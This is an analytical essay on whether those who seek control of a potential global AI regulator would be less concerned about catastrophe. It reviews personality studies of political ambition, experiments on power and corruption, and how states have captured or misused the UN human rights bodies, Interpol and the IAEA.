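People who seek control to prevent a catastrophe can make one more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that control by any of the hundred people in the earlier example would add 3 points to the risk, but that each person's estimate of the effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. About ten of the 64 people who fear catastrophe and have little taste for control will wrongly believe that they would cut the risk by enough to justify a bid. About twelve of the 16 who fear catastrophe and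 love control will also bid, as will all four of those who love control and are not much worried. About 15 per cent of these 26 bidders have low concern, a smaller share than in the population as a whole, yet whichever of them wins will increase the risk.

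## What studies of individuals show about who seeks power

Psychologists and political scientists have surveyed people who want to be politicians, and some who became politicians, mostly using one of two sets of questions about personality. Nobody has surveyed people who want to run a global AI regulator, because no such job exists yet.

One set of questionnaires measures the dark triad: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse). All three are matters of degree, and researchers do not use the questionnaires to diagnose anyone. The other set measures honesty-humility, one of six dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality. People score low if they are willing to manipulate others and bend rules, want money and status, and feel entitled to special treatment.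 Low scorers also tend to score high on the dark triad.

In the formula used earlier, a wish for status is fairly close to p, the taste for control, but neither questionnaire measures anything as close to c, the concern about catastrophe. Someone with little empathy might care less about a disaster that killed strangers, but a selfish and fearful person might fear it more than most people do.

### Wanting to run

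Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, surveyed 804 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in the autumn of 2020. They measured the dark triad with the twelve-question "Dirty Dozen", and also measured a "light triad" of faith in humanity, belief in everyone's worth, and a habit of treating people as more than means to an end. With age, sex, income and other characteristics held constant, people at the top of the dark scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than those at the bottom to have thought "many times" about running for office, and about 40 points more likely to feel qualified to run. The light triad made no detectable difference to thinking about running, and added about 10 points to the chance of feeling qualified.

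These effects are suspiciously large. The correlations between the three dark traits were between 0.81 and 0.89, whereas Bell, Kowalski and colleagues (2021), in *Political Hearts of Darkness*, describe such correlations as usually moderate. They also cite criticism that the Dirty Dozen misses important aspects of psychopathy. Peterson and Palmer's more Machiavellian respondents reported doing more charitable work as well as more political activity. Some of the paid respondents may have said yes to everything, which would produce the large effects, the high correlations and the reports of charitable work.

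Other surveys found similar results, with some differences between traits. In *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (2019), Peterson and Palmer found that Machiavellian people expected to enjoy campaigning and to win. Narcissistic people felt qualified and had thought about running, but were less interested in the work of a campaign. That work may deter some narcissists from running for election, but it would not deter them from seeking a post that governments fill by appointment. In *Why Do They Run?* (2019), Blais, Pruysers and Chen tested the dark triad and HEXACO traits in Canada and found that extraversion, narcissism and low honesty-humility were especially good predictors of political ambition.

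The best evidence comes from a 2022 survey of 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, reported in *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured each HEXACO trait with four questions, and asked people whether they had thought about running for office, felt at least somewhat qualified, had been asked to run, and had run. People with lower honesty-humility were more likely to say yes to all four, after allowing for the other traits, age, sex, education, income and interest in politics.

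| | Change from the 25th to the 75th percentile of honesty-humility | Predicted chance at the lowest score | Predicted chance at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | −6 points | 38% | 13% |
| Feels qualified | −9 points | 65% | 29% |
| Has been asked to run | −2 points | 14% | 6% |
| Has run | −3 points | 21% | 2% |

Few people have the extreme scores behind the large differences in the right-hand columns, so the change between the 25th and 75th percentiles gives a better idea of how much selection there is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of a less honest group have run for office, and 7 per cent of an equally large but more honest group. The less honest group then supplies 10 of every 17 candidates, or 59 per cent. This is a real selection effect, but it would leave plenty of honest candidates to choose from.

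The relationship was steepest at the bottom of the scale, so very dishonest people account for much of it. That is mildly encouraging for proposals to screen leaders for malevolent traits, such as those of David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, because a screen would need to catch only the worst people. But candidates for a powerful job would have much more reason to lie on a questionnaire than anonymous members of an online panel do.

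The survey has weaknesses. It measured the trait with only four questions, though short questionnaires usually make relationships look weaker than they are. The respondents came from a commercial panel, which van de Wardt and colleagues weighted to resemble each electorate. More importantly, nobody can tell from the answers why less honest people were asked to run more often. Party recruiters may like ruthless candidates or fail to spot them, or the candidates may put themselves forward until somebody asks. The reason matters a great deal for a regulator whose director would be appointed by governments.

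The other HEXACO traits don't suggest that candidates are generally unpleasant. More agreeable people were slightly more likely to have run, and more conscientious people were less likely. Van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may dislike the risks of a political career. If they also dislike risks to everyone else, that would matter more for a safety regulator than for a town council, but the survey didn't measure whether they do.

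### Running and winning

*Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (Sendinc and Hatemi, 2023) compared Americans who had run for office with those who had not. It measured narcissism by asking people whether they were narcissists, which is more reasonable than it sounds because narcissists often don't mind admitting it. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025), which covers dark traits in political figures, reports that the people with the highest scores were five times as likely to have run as those with the lowest. People one standard deviation above the average were twice as likely to have run as people one below it. But only 29 of the 818 people in the sample had ever run, so different answers from a handful of them could have changed the ratio considerably.

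Van de Wardt and colleagues also cite American evidence that people with more empathy are more likely to run for office. Politics may attract empathetic people as well as people who admire themselves.

Narcissism has several parts, and at least among ordinary voters, they do not all relate to political participation in the same way. Fazekas and Hatemi used a 40-item questionnaire and found that narcissistic people do more of almost everything in politics, from signing petitions to donating money. Penn State's *Higher narcissism may be linked more political participation* lists the samples as 500 Americans and 2,450 Danes in nationally representative surveys, and 2,280 more Americans online. The parts of narcissism that went with more participation were a sense of superiority and a liking for authority and leadership. People who felt entitled and exploited others were less likely to vote in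 midterm elections. A liking for authority is nearly the same thing as a high p, whereas a willingness to exploit people seems more likely to go with a low c.

The main evidence against a selection effect in politics is a 2019 study by Gijs Schumacher and Ingo Zettler, in which candidates for the Danish parliament rated themselves higher in honesty-humility than the general population did. Van de Wardt and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with their own results. Politicians may flatter themselves in surveys meant for politicians. Alternatively, dishonest people may be common in local politics, where most of the five-country respondents had probably run, but parties and voters may reject them before they reach the national parliament. Van de Wardt and colleagues could not test the second explanation because they had not asked which office people ran for or whether they won.

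German data weakly support the idea that candidates with darker personalities are weeded out. In *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) contacted 3,842 candidates after six state elections and got usable answers from 1,632. The candidates rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with six statements such as "I want my rivals to fail". Their average score was 2.50, about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had scored on other questionnaires about dark traits. This comparison is rough because the questionnaires differed and students don't represent the public well. Candidates who won seats scored about 0.13 points lower than those who lost, but the difference disappeared after controlling for the HEXACO personality traits. Voters and parties had not favoured the darker candidates, but they had done little to keep them out.

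### Politicians judged from a distance

Prominent politicians rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so most researchers ask other people about them. Smith and colleagues found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians, published between 2002 and 2025. Four-fifths relied at least partly on ratings by experts or members of the public. Half of the studies covered only the United States, and nearly half reported findings about Donald Trump.

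Public ratings of politicians depend as much on the rater as on the politician. In one set of American surveys, strong Democrats gave Trump an average Machiavellianism score of 6.50, while strong Republicans gave him 3.80. Experts may be more accurate, but their ratings also differ greatly from self-reports. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave 49 leading candidates in 22 countries an average dark-triad score of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 65 per cent of the way up. The German state candidates put themselves about 38 per cent of the way up their own scale. The difference may be because top politicians have darker personalities than state candidates, or because experts judge famous people harshly.

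Most of these studies also compare politicians with one another, so they can't show whether politicians differ from everyone else. They are better at showing what dark traits do once someone is in politics, where the results are mixed. In one international study, candidates whom experts rated a point higher in psychopathy won about 6 per cent more of the vote. Ratings of 42 American presidents linked "fearless dominance", the bold and unflappable part of psychopathy, with better crisis management and persuasion. The impulsive and antisocial part was linked to almost no benefits and to attempts at impeachment. More narcissistic presidents were rated greater but were more likely to behave unethically. Among British local politicians, Machiavellianism did not predict worse ratings of their performance.

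A regulator with emergency powers might need a director who stays calm while a dangerous model is spreading. Some traits that personality tests count as dark could therefore be useful in the job, and excluding every bold candidate would risk losing good directors. But calmness in a crisis may come from good judgement or from not caring much how the crisis ends.

### Who applies for government jobs

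A global regulator's staff would mostly be unelected inspectors, engineers and lawyers, so studies of civil servants are more relevant than studies of politicians. Some of these studies test how people behave instead of relying on what they say about themselves.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had students in India roll dice and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a long run of high numbers is very unlikely without cheating. More than a third of the students reported scores that honest rolling would produce only 1 per cent of the time, according to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds*. The apparent cheats were 6.3 per cent more likely than the others to want a government job, while students who behaved generously in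 other tasks were less likely to want one. Hanna and Wang also gave the dice task to serving officials and found that cheating on it predicted corruption at work. Selecting applicants by ability would not have changed the average level of dishonesty.

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), by Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon and colleagues, found the reverse in Denmark, where more honest students were keener to work for the state. Their explanation is that dishonest people care more about money. Danish officials have few chances to take bribes, so dishonest Danes who want to be rich go into the private sector. Indian officials may have more opportunities for illicit income, which would make government jobs attractive to dishonest people there. Barfort and colleagues also found that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants in Denmark.

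Which people a job attracts seems to depend on what it offers. An international inspector with modest pay, closely audited work and few favours to sell would be closer to the Danish case. An official who could quietly decide which company gets a licence worth billions would be closer to the Indian one. The comparison suggests that reducing what officials can gain from a post may improve the pool of applicants as well as the behaviour of those who get the job. It is less informative about people who want influence for its own sake, since they might happily accept a low salary.

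### The effect of power on people who did not seek it

It is difficult to tell a selection effect from a corrupting effect by observing real officials, because offices are not assigned at random. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned students at a Swiss university to be leaders or followers (Government Executive, 2014).

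Each leader divided real money between themselves and their followers. A leader could take more than the fair amount, but every 5 units gained cost the followers 6, so the group as a whole ended up with less. The experimenters varied a leader's power by changing the number of followers and the number of ways the leader could divide the money. In one of the experiments, participants had said beforehand what a responsible leader ought to do, and the leaders knew the answer.

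The team described a leader's choice with a simple model. Let x be the amount of taking, n the most that people regard as acceptable, L the leader's starting money and l the leader's gain from each unit of x. The leader's satisfaction is

L + lx − g × max(x − n, 0)

where g is the discomfort of going one unit past what people accept. Up to n, taking is free of guilt. Beyond n, the leader continues only if l is greater than g. Bendahan and colleagues assume that g falls as power grows, because powerful people pay less attention to norms and to those below them. Suppose, for illustration, that l is 5. A leader whose g is 6 stops at n, but if more power reduces g to 4, the same leader takes as much as the rules allow.

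The results supported the model. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more corrupt. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made decisions repeatedly, and those with both high power and high testosterone behaved worst. Leaders who scored high on honesty were less greedy at the start, but this did not protect them from the effect of power. The finding weakens the case for trying to make a regulator safe by choosing honest people and then trusting them.

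The stakes were small, and the leaders were students who would not meet their followers at work the next day. Real officials have to worry about auditors, newspapers and their reputations, but they also face much larger temptations and have many more years in which to give in to them. Because the experiment assigned leaders at random, it shows that power can corrupt without any selection effect, but not how much of the misconduct of real officials comes from each effect.

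The corrupting effect also makes the surveys harder to interpret. Mead (2018) suggested that gaining power might make people more narcissistic, especially those with high testosterone. If so, people who have held office may score high because holding it changed them. Van de Wardt and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since personality changes little after about the age of 30. People who have only thought about running show the same pattern, even though they have not had the power of office.

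### Kemp's history of ruthless elites

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that status-seeking elites have repeatedly driven their own societies to collapse. He studied several hundred societies, from the first cities to modern Somalia, and according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, he used historical databases, archaeology and anthropology.

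Kemp calls a large society that rests on hierarchies of domination a "Goliath". Ted Trainer's review for Resilience, *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), lists the three conditions that Kemp thinks produce one: resources that are easy to loot, such as stored grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that people can't easily leave. Under these conditions, a small number of people with dark-triad traits can get to the top and rearrange society to enrich themselves. As they take more, the society becomes fragile, and it collapses after two or three centuries on average.

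Databases can record when a state fell and how unequal it was, but Bronze Age kings never took personality tests such as the Dirty Dozen, so Kemp has to infer rulers' characters from their conduct. A king who seized his neighbours' grain may have been a psychopath, or a fairly ordinary man who had an army and expected his neighbours to seize his grain first. The historical record fits a selection effect, a corrupting effect and structural power-seeking about equally well.

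Some of Kemp's own evidence suggests that institutions matter more than personality. Many foraging societies had ways of restraining people who tried to dominate. They belittled the meat that a successful hunter brought home so that he would not think himself superior, and occasionally they killed a man who persisted. These customs would have been pointless if nobody had wanted to dominate, but neighbours could stop those who did, at least until grain stores and bronze weapons changed the balance of power.

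Trainer, who wants people to live in small self-governing communities, accepts Kemp's account of how elites dominate but finds his view of every state as an empire debatable. He also complains that Kemp's book hardly mentions capitalism, and he calls its remedies naive. Kemp would tax wealth, cancel debts, break up monopolies and put dangerous technologies under democratic control, and Trainer asks how anyone could do this while the elites are still in charge. Anyone who proposes a global regulator has to answer the same question, because the states and companies it would restrain have the power to block it.

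If Kemp is right, his history is also relevant to the argument that rulers will avoid catastrophe to save themselves. He thinks collapse was often better for ordinary people than for the richest 1 per cent, so the elites who undermined their societies did so even though they had the most to lose. But when a society takes centuries to fail, each generation of rulers has a good chance of living out their lives in comfort before it does. A disaster from AI or an engineered pathogen could happen within one director's term, which might make the director more careful.

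### Gambling with other people's lives

None of these surveys asked people how much personal gain they would give up to make a global disaster less likely, but a few findings are related to that question.

The most relevant studies that Smith and colleagues review are two by Harden of 19 American presidents who served between 1897 and 2009. Presidents whom experts had rated as more narcissistic were more likely to start conflicts with other states unilaterally, and their wars lasted longer. The three with the highest ratings, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, were responsible for about half of the conflicts. A president who starts or prolongs a war risks other people's lives. But the sample is small, and the experts knew how each presidency had turned out. They may, for example, have rated Johnson as more narcissistic than he was because they knew he had escalated the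 Vietnam War.

Bell and colleagues mention a study in which people with high dark-triad scores were more likely to prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later. Such people would presumably worry less about a danger ten years away, but they might still fear one due next month. The study is therefore evidence about patience and only indirectly about concern for others.

Emotionality, one of the HEXACO personality traits, includes fearfulness and anxiety. Van de Wardt and colleagues found that people who scored higher on emotionality felt less qualified for office but were no less likely to have run. There is therefore little sign here that elections drive away people who are easily frightened, although fear for oneself is different from fear for the world.

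Evidence from local elections may also be a poor guide to global regulators, because a council candidate has to knock on doors, whereas the head of an international agency has to persuade governments. Bell and colleagues describe evidence that Machiavellian people believe they can control small groups but not society at large, which might put them off mass politics. Winning over a few dozen ambassadors in private would suit them much better. If that is right, surveys of would-be politicians may understate how many Machiavellians would compete for an international post.

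Researchers could test concern about catastrophe more directly by adapting Bendahan and colleagues' game. In the adapted version, leaders could increase their own payment by accepting a small chance that everyone in the group, including the leader, would lose everything. Some leaders would be assigned the role at random and others would compete for it. If those who competed took bigger gambles, that would be evidence that people who seek power are less concerned about disaster, and the size of the gambles would give some idea of how much less.

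## How governments have gained influence over international bodies they wished to weaken

If the selection argument holds for states, those least committed to an international body's purpose should sit on it more often than others do. This can be checked because there is a public record of the seats states win and how they vote. The UN's human rights bodies provide the best test, because independent researchers rate how governments treat their people whether or not those governments have a seat.

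### Repressive states on the Commission on Human Rights

The UN Commission on Human Rights, founded in 1946, investigated and publicised abuses but could not punish anyone. By the end it had 53 member states, serving three-year terms. Regional groups of countries nominated candidates, and the 54 governments on the UN's Economic and Social Council elected them. Human Rights Watch (2006) reported that each region usually proposed exactly as many countries as it had seats, so the council had little choice and approved the list.

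*Sins of Commission* (Sachs, 2003) compared membership of the UN Commission on Human Rights from 1972 to 2002 with the research group Freedom House's ratings of political and civil liberty. For most of that time members had better ratings than non-members. From 1999 the pattern reversed, and the change came from the most repressive governments. Of the states with the worst possible rating in 2000 to 2002, 45.2 per cent held a seat the following year, compared with 26.6 per cent of all states. The difference remained after Sachs adjusted for the number of seats each region had.

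One possible reason for the timing is that the Commission had become more threatening. In *Trojan Horses in Liberal International Organizations?*, Meyerrose and Nooruddin review research showing that the Commission's work expanded after the Cold War, reached furthest in the mid-1990s and increasingly targeted the worst violators. Governments have more reason to seek a seat that protects them from investigation when investigations are likely. This would fit the idea that stronger regulators attract more determined attempts at capture, but two trends over a few years are weak evidence. The most repressive states had also been over-represented from 1990 to 1994, which Sachs attributes partly to the addition of ten seats, mostly for regions with many unfree countries.

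Some governments on the UN Commission on Human Rights had an obvious interest in blocking investigations of themselves. In March 1977 the Commission shelved a proposal to investigate Uganda, which was a member, although Idi Amin's regime had by then killed an estimated 100,000 people. Iraq was a member while it was attacking Kurdish villages with chemical weapons in 1987 and 1988, and it then won another term. The number of investigations such members prevented is unknown, because there is no record of those that nobody dared to propose.

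The Commission's most repressive members improved more over five years than similar states outside it. Defenders of open membership argued that repressive governments would improve by working alongside freer ones, but Sachs traced most of this improvement to Amin's fall in 1979 and the collapse of the Soviet bloc, neither of which had anything to do with membership.

### The 2006 reform

In his 2005 report *In Larger Freedom*, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, wrote that states had sought seats on the UN Commission on Human Rights "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". The Independent reported at the time that he proposed replacing it with a smaller council, elected by a two-thirds majority of the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

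The Assembly adopted a weaker version. On 15 March 2006 it created the Human Rights Council by 170 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Establishes New Human Rights Council by Vote* (2006). Each of the Council's 47 members must win the votes of more than half of the whole Assembly in a secret ballot, which meant 96 votes then and means 97 now. A state that has served two consecutive terms cannot be re-elected immediately. Voters are supposed to consider a candidate's human rights record, but no record disqualifies a candidate. The Assembly can suspend a member that commits gross and systematic human rights violations if two-thirds of those present and voting agree.

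The United States voted against the resolution because it thought the rules did too little to keep abusers out. Cuba had the opposite objection, that a country could win its seat with 96 votes and then be removed by fewer.

The first election to the UN Human Rights Council went fairly well. Scoop's *U.N.: New Council Must Champion Fight for Rights*, which carries a statement by Human Rights Watch, lists Sudan, Zimbabwe, Libya and Syria among the recent Commission members that did not stand. Iran and Venezuela stood and lost, but China, Russia and Cuba won seats.

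Chilton and Golan-Vilella (2016), in *Did the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Council*, compared members with non-members over the last eight years of the UN Commission on Human Rights and the first eight of the Council that replaced it. They used a score that combines thirteen sources on repression and runs from roughly −3 to 3. From 1998 to 2005 the average member scored 0.57 lower than the average non-member. After the reform the gap was 0.37, about a third smaller.

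Much of the rest seems to have come from a shortage of candidates. Between 2006 and 2012, 21 of the 35 regional races had exactly as many candidates as seats. Even in 2006, Africa put up 13 countries for 13 places. In contested races, the winners usually had better records than the losers. Chilton and Golan-Vilella add that countries with good records may stay out because they expect to lose. On this evidence, the selection happened mainly before the vote, when governments decided whether to stand and regional groups settled their lists.

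The gap is also an imperfect measure of bad intentions. After the reform, African members had slightly better records than other African states. Members from the Western group scored 0.48 lower than other countries in that group, though probably few of them wanted a seat to hide atrocities. Chilton and Golan-Vilella point out that small countries with excellent records may not have enough diplomats to serve. Large countries do, but they also have more police, more prisons and sometimes more wars. This would make members look worse on average even if no government wanted to weaken the Council. In the Asia-Pacific group the gap was 0.93, and size is less likely to explain all of that.

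Competition has not improved since. On 13 October 2026, for the second year running, no region put up more candidates than it had seats, as the Associated Press reported in *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026). One of the 15 winners was Burundi, whose government has silenced critics through killings, disappearances and torture, according to CIVICUS's *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026). Burundi received 160 votes, the fewest of any candidate, but this was far more than it needed and more than the 129 that Annan's two-thirds rule would have required.

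CIVICUS counts five elections to the UN Human Rights Council since 2006 without a contested race. ISHR's *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) gives six, but includes 2008 and 2009, when some regions had more candidates than seats by Chilton and Golan-Vilella's count. The limit on consecutive terms has removed powerful members more reliably than elections have. China and Cuba leave the Council this year because they have served two consecutive terms, although CIVICUS expects them to stand again in 2027.

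A week before it was re-elected to the UN Human Rights Council, Burundi used its seat to force a vote on whether to keep the UN expert who investigates abuses in Burundi, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2026). The Council voted 22 to 7 to keep the expert, with 17 abstentions, so fewer members supported the investigation than opposed it or abstained.

### Suspending Libya and Russia

The General Assembly first used its power to suspend members of the Human Rights Council against Libya, which had won its seat in 2010, when each region put forward only as many candidates as it had seats to fill. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's government attacked protesters, and on 1 March the Assembly suspended Libya by consensus, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Suspends Libya from Human Rights Council*. Libyan diplomats had already begun to desert Gaddafi, which made agreement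 easier. The Assembly restored Libya's membership that November, after his fall.

Russia still had a functioning government and the support of many friendly governments. On 7 April 2022, after reports that Russian troops had massacred civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. UN News' *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council* (2022) explains that the two-thirds rule ignores abstentions. Russia's opponents therefore had 79 per cent of the votes that counted. Electing a member to the Council takes more than 93 votes, an imbalance that Cuba had complained about in 2006.

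The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text to Suspend Russian Federation from Human Rights Council* records objections to the suspension. Senegal abstained because an official inquiry into the alleged crimes had not yet reported. Cuba warned that any country of the global South might be suspended next. Russia announced that it was leaving the Council anyway, which the British representative compared to someone resigning while being fired.

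When Russia stood for election to the UN Human Rights Council again in 2023, many people questioned the Council's integrity and future, according to the Universal Rights Group. This time eastern Europe had three candidates for two seats, and Russia got 83 votes and lost to Bulgaria and Albania. The General Assembly kept Russia out without having to establish that it had committed any particular crime. The suspension and the defeat deprived Russia of a vote on the Council's investigations, but did not change what it did in Ukraine.

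A state can also weaken the Council by leaving it. President Trump withdrew the United States in both of his terms, accusing the Council of bias against Israel.

### What governments want from membership

Only some governments join human rights bodies to protect themselves. Meyerrose and Nooruddin describe research in which new democracies joined at higher rates than dictatorships or established democracies. New democracies seem to have used international obligations to make their promises of reform more believable. Authoritarian governments, by contrast, sought seats on the Commission to weaken its standards and shift attention from political freedoms to economic questions.

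Meyerrose and Nooruddin examined the Council's votes on 120 resolutions against particular countries between 2006 and 2021. States that had been democracies in 1995 but had since become substantially less democratic were about twice as likely as others to vote no rather than yes, after allowing for their current level of democracy, how often they voted with the United States and several other factors. An entrance test would have missed many of these states, because their governments changed after they joined. The Council adopted all 120 resolutions, so the data exclude any that failed or never reached a vote.

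*The Backsliding Bloc?*, a later work by Meyerrose and Nooruddin, found that backsliding states still endorse the international order in general but oppose its more intrusive institutions. A global regime with the right to inspect laboratories would necessarily be intrusive.

Governments can do most of this without wanting control for its own sake. Burundi would presumably care much less about the Council if the Council stopped investigating it, so its pursuit of a seat may be purely structural power-seeking. Excluding governments that want power for its own sake would therefore miss many that only want to be left alone.

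### Interpol's wanted notices

Governments can use Interpol, through which police forces in 196 countries exchange information, to attack others as well as to defend themselves. A country that wants someone arrested abroad can ask Interpol to publish a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find the person and hold them for extradition. Interpol has no officers who can make arrests, and each country decides what legal force a notice has. Governments can also send a wanted request, called a diffusion, directly to other countries' police through Interpol's network. Interpol's constitution forbids it from taking part in political, military, religious or racial matters.

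Governments can abuse Interpol's system because the police who make an arrest usually know only what the accusing government has told them about the case. In August 2017, at Turkey's request, Spanish police arrested Doğan Akhanlı, a German writer who had criticised the Turkish government. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer whom Australia had accepted as a refugee, on a red notice obtained by Bahrain. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

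Interpol published fewer than 2,000 red notices a year in the early 2000s and more than 10,000 a year by the middle of the next decade, partly because a new electronic system had made them easier to request. Its checks had not kept up, and it began to reform them. In 2015 it adopted a policy against notices targeting refugees at the request of their home countries. The next year it set up a task force to review red notices before publication. Since March 2017, decisions by its review body, the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, have been binding on Interpol. Anyone can ask the commission to delete information about them, and it is supposed to decide within nine months.

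Governments have also competed for Interpol's presidency, a part-time post with less influence over daily work than the secretary general's. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, won it in 2016. He disappeared on a visit to China two years later and went to prison for bribery. The Russian candidate to replace him, Alexander Prokopchuk, lost to Kim Jong-yang of South Korea by 61 votes to 101 after Western politicians and Russian exiles campaigned against him. In 2021 members elected Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, a general from the United Arab Emirates, despite protests from human rights groups. Lucas Philippe, a French police official, succeeded him in November 2025.

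A government can misuse the notices without holding the presidency, though the contests for that office got a lot of attention. Turkey and Bahrain made their requests as ordinary members. Winning high office may matter less in a body where every member can use a tool as powerful as the notices.

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, several governments asked Interpol to suspend it. Interpol kept Russia as a member, but its headquarters began checking Russian diffusions before other countries received them. This removed the part of membership Russia was most likely to abuse, while letting police keep exchanging information about ordinary criminals.

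Interpol's record since 2025 is mixed at best. In January 2026 the BBC and the French news site Disclose reported on leaked Interpol files, which showed more complaints about requests from Russia over the previous decade than about those from any other country. Hundreds of people had got Russian requests overturned. The outlets' source also said that Interpol had quietly dropped some of its extra checks on Russia in 2025. The successful complaints are evidence that the review body works, but also that many bad requests get through. People can complain only if they find out that they are on a list.

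A successful review comes too late for some people. Moroccan police arrested the Uyghur activist Idris Hasan in July 2021 because of a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but Morocco kept him in prison until February 2025.

### Nuclear control with and without a veto

The United States proposed a much stronger international body in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. Baruch insisted that any state that broke the rules must face swift punishment, and that no state could use a veto in the UN Security Council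 to escape it.

The ban on vetoes would have kept powerful states from exempting themselves, but most UN members were then friendly with the United States, so Soviet leaders could expect to lose any vote on punishment. The plan also required them to let in inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and he refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

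The veto clause may not have decided the outcome, because Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect his laboratories. But Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose earlier report was the basis of the plan, thought Baruch's demands on punishment would guarantee a Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union chose to stay out of a plan that would have let its rivals outvote it on a matter of survival, though Baruch had not tried to exclude it.

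The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, asks much less of powerful states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. The board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, subject to the full membership's approval. This choice matters a great deal because the director general appoints many of the senior staff and oversees the recruitment of inspectors.

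No state has a veto on the board, but the board cannot punish anyone. If it finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report the case to the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States do have vetoes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only these five states to have nuclear weapons, and they do not have to accept the full inspections that other parties do. This exemption was part of the bargain, so they did not need to capture the agency to get it. In exchange, both Cold War superpowers supported the agency, which had 178 member states by 2024.

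Members have occasionally excluded a government. In 1977 the board gave South Africa's designated seat to Egypt, and two years later the agency's general conference refused to accept the South African delegation. Members objected to apartheid and were suspicious of South Africa's nuclear work. South Africa went on to build six nuclear bombs in secret, which it dismantled before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Losing its board seat did not stop it from building the bombs, though the government was already trying to build one and might have done the same had it kept the seat.

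In 1982, the year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation until the following year. This is a hard problem for any exclusion rule, because members that exclude a state may also lose a more important ally of that state.

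The International Atomic Energy Agency has attracted members more easily than it has kept the trust of the states it inspects. An Iranian opposition group, rather than the agency's inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions. Iran accepted strict limits on the programme in a 2015 deal. According to Wasil and colleagues, it still complied at first after the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, but complied less as American sanctions increased.

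On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency of helping to justify the attack and suspended cooperation with its inspectors. The board's rules had worked as intended, but Iran still did not see the states that voted against it as neutral judges.

When every member has a veto, a government can obstruct a body without winning an election or placing its own people on the staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Russia can therefore block any update to the lists of controlled goods, and critics accuse it of doing so.

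### What weak bodies cannot show about strong ones

None of these bodies has coercive power over a decisive technology. The Human Rights Council can embarrass a government, Interpol can pass on a request for an arrest, and the nuclear agency can report what its inspectors find. Influence over them has therefore had limited value and done limited damage, though the harm to individuals such as Idris Hasan has still been serious. The authority Baruch proposed would have been far more valuable to control, but it was never created, so nobody knows who would have tried hardest to control it.

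The Commission's history from the 1990s gives some reason to think that a stronger body could face a worse selection problem, but it could also attract better candidates. Many Council races are uncontested partly because countries with good records don't think a seat is worth the trouble. They might think differently about a seat on a body that could cut off their supply of chips. The existing cases don't show which effect would be larger.

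A government's human rights record may also be a poor indicator of its concern about catastrophe. In the 1960s the Soviet Union sent dissidents to labour camps while its diplomats worked with the Americans to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

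## Why a captured world regulator could be worse than none, and how to weigh the two risks

When Russia or Burundi gains influence over an international body today, other governments remain outside its control. They can take in refugees, publish evidence of abuses and, as a last resort, fight. A global regime strong enough to stop every state from building a dangerous technology might weaken all these checks, and its capture could then do more harm than the technology would have.

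### What capture at world level takes away

Bostrom himself warns that stronger global governance could create "a world order with single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest group captured a world government, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative, so nobody would discover a better one. Bostrom also thinks such a government might be more prone to paralysis and to drifting away from the public interest, because it would be further from its people than national governments are. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

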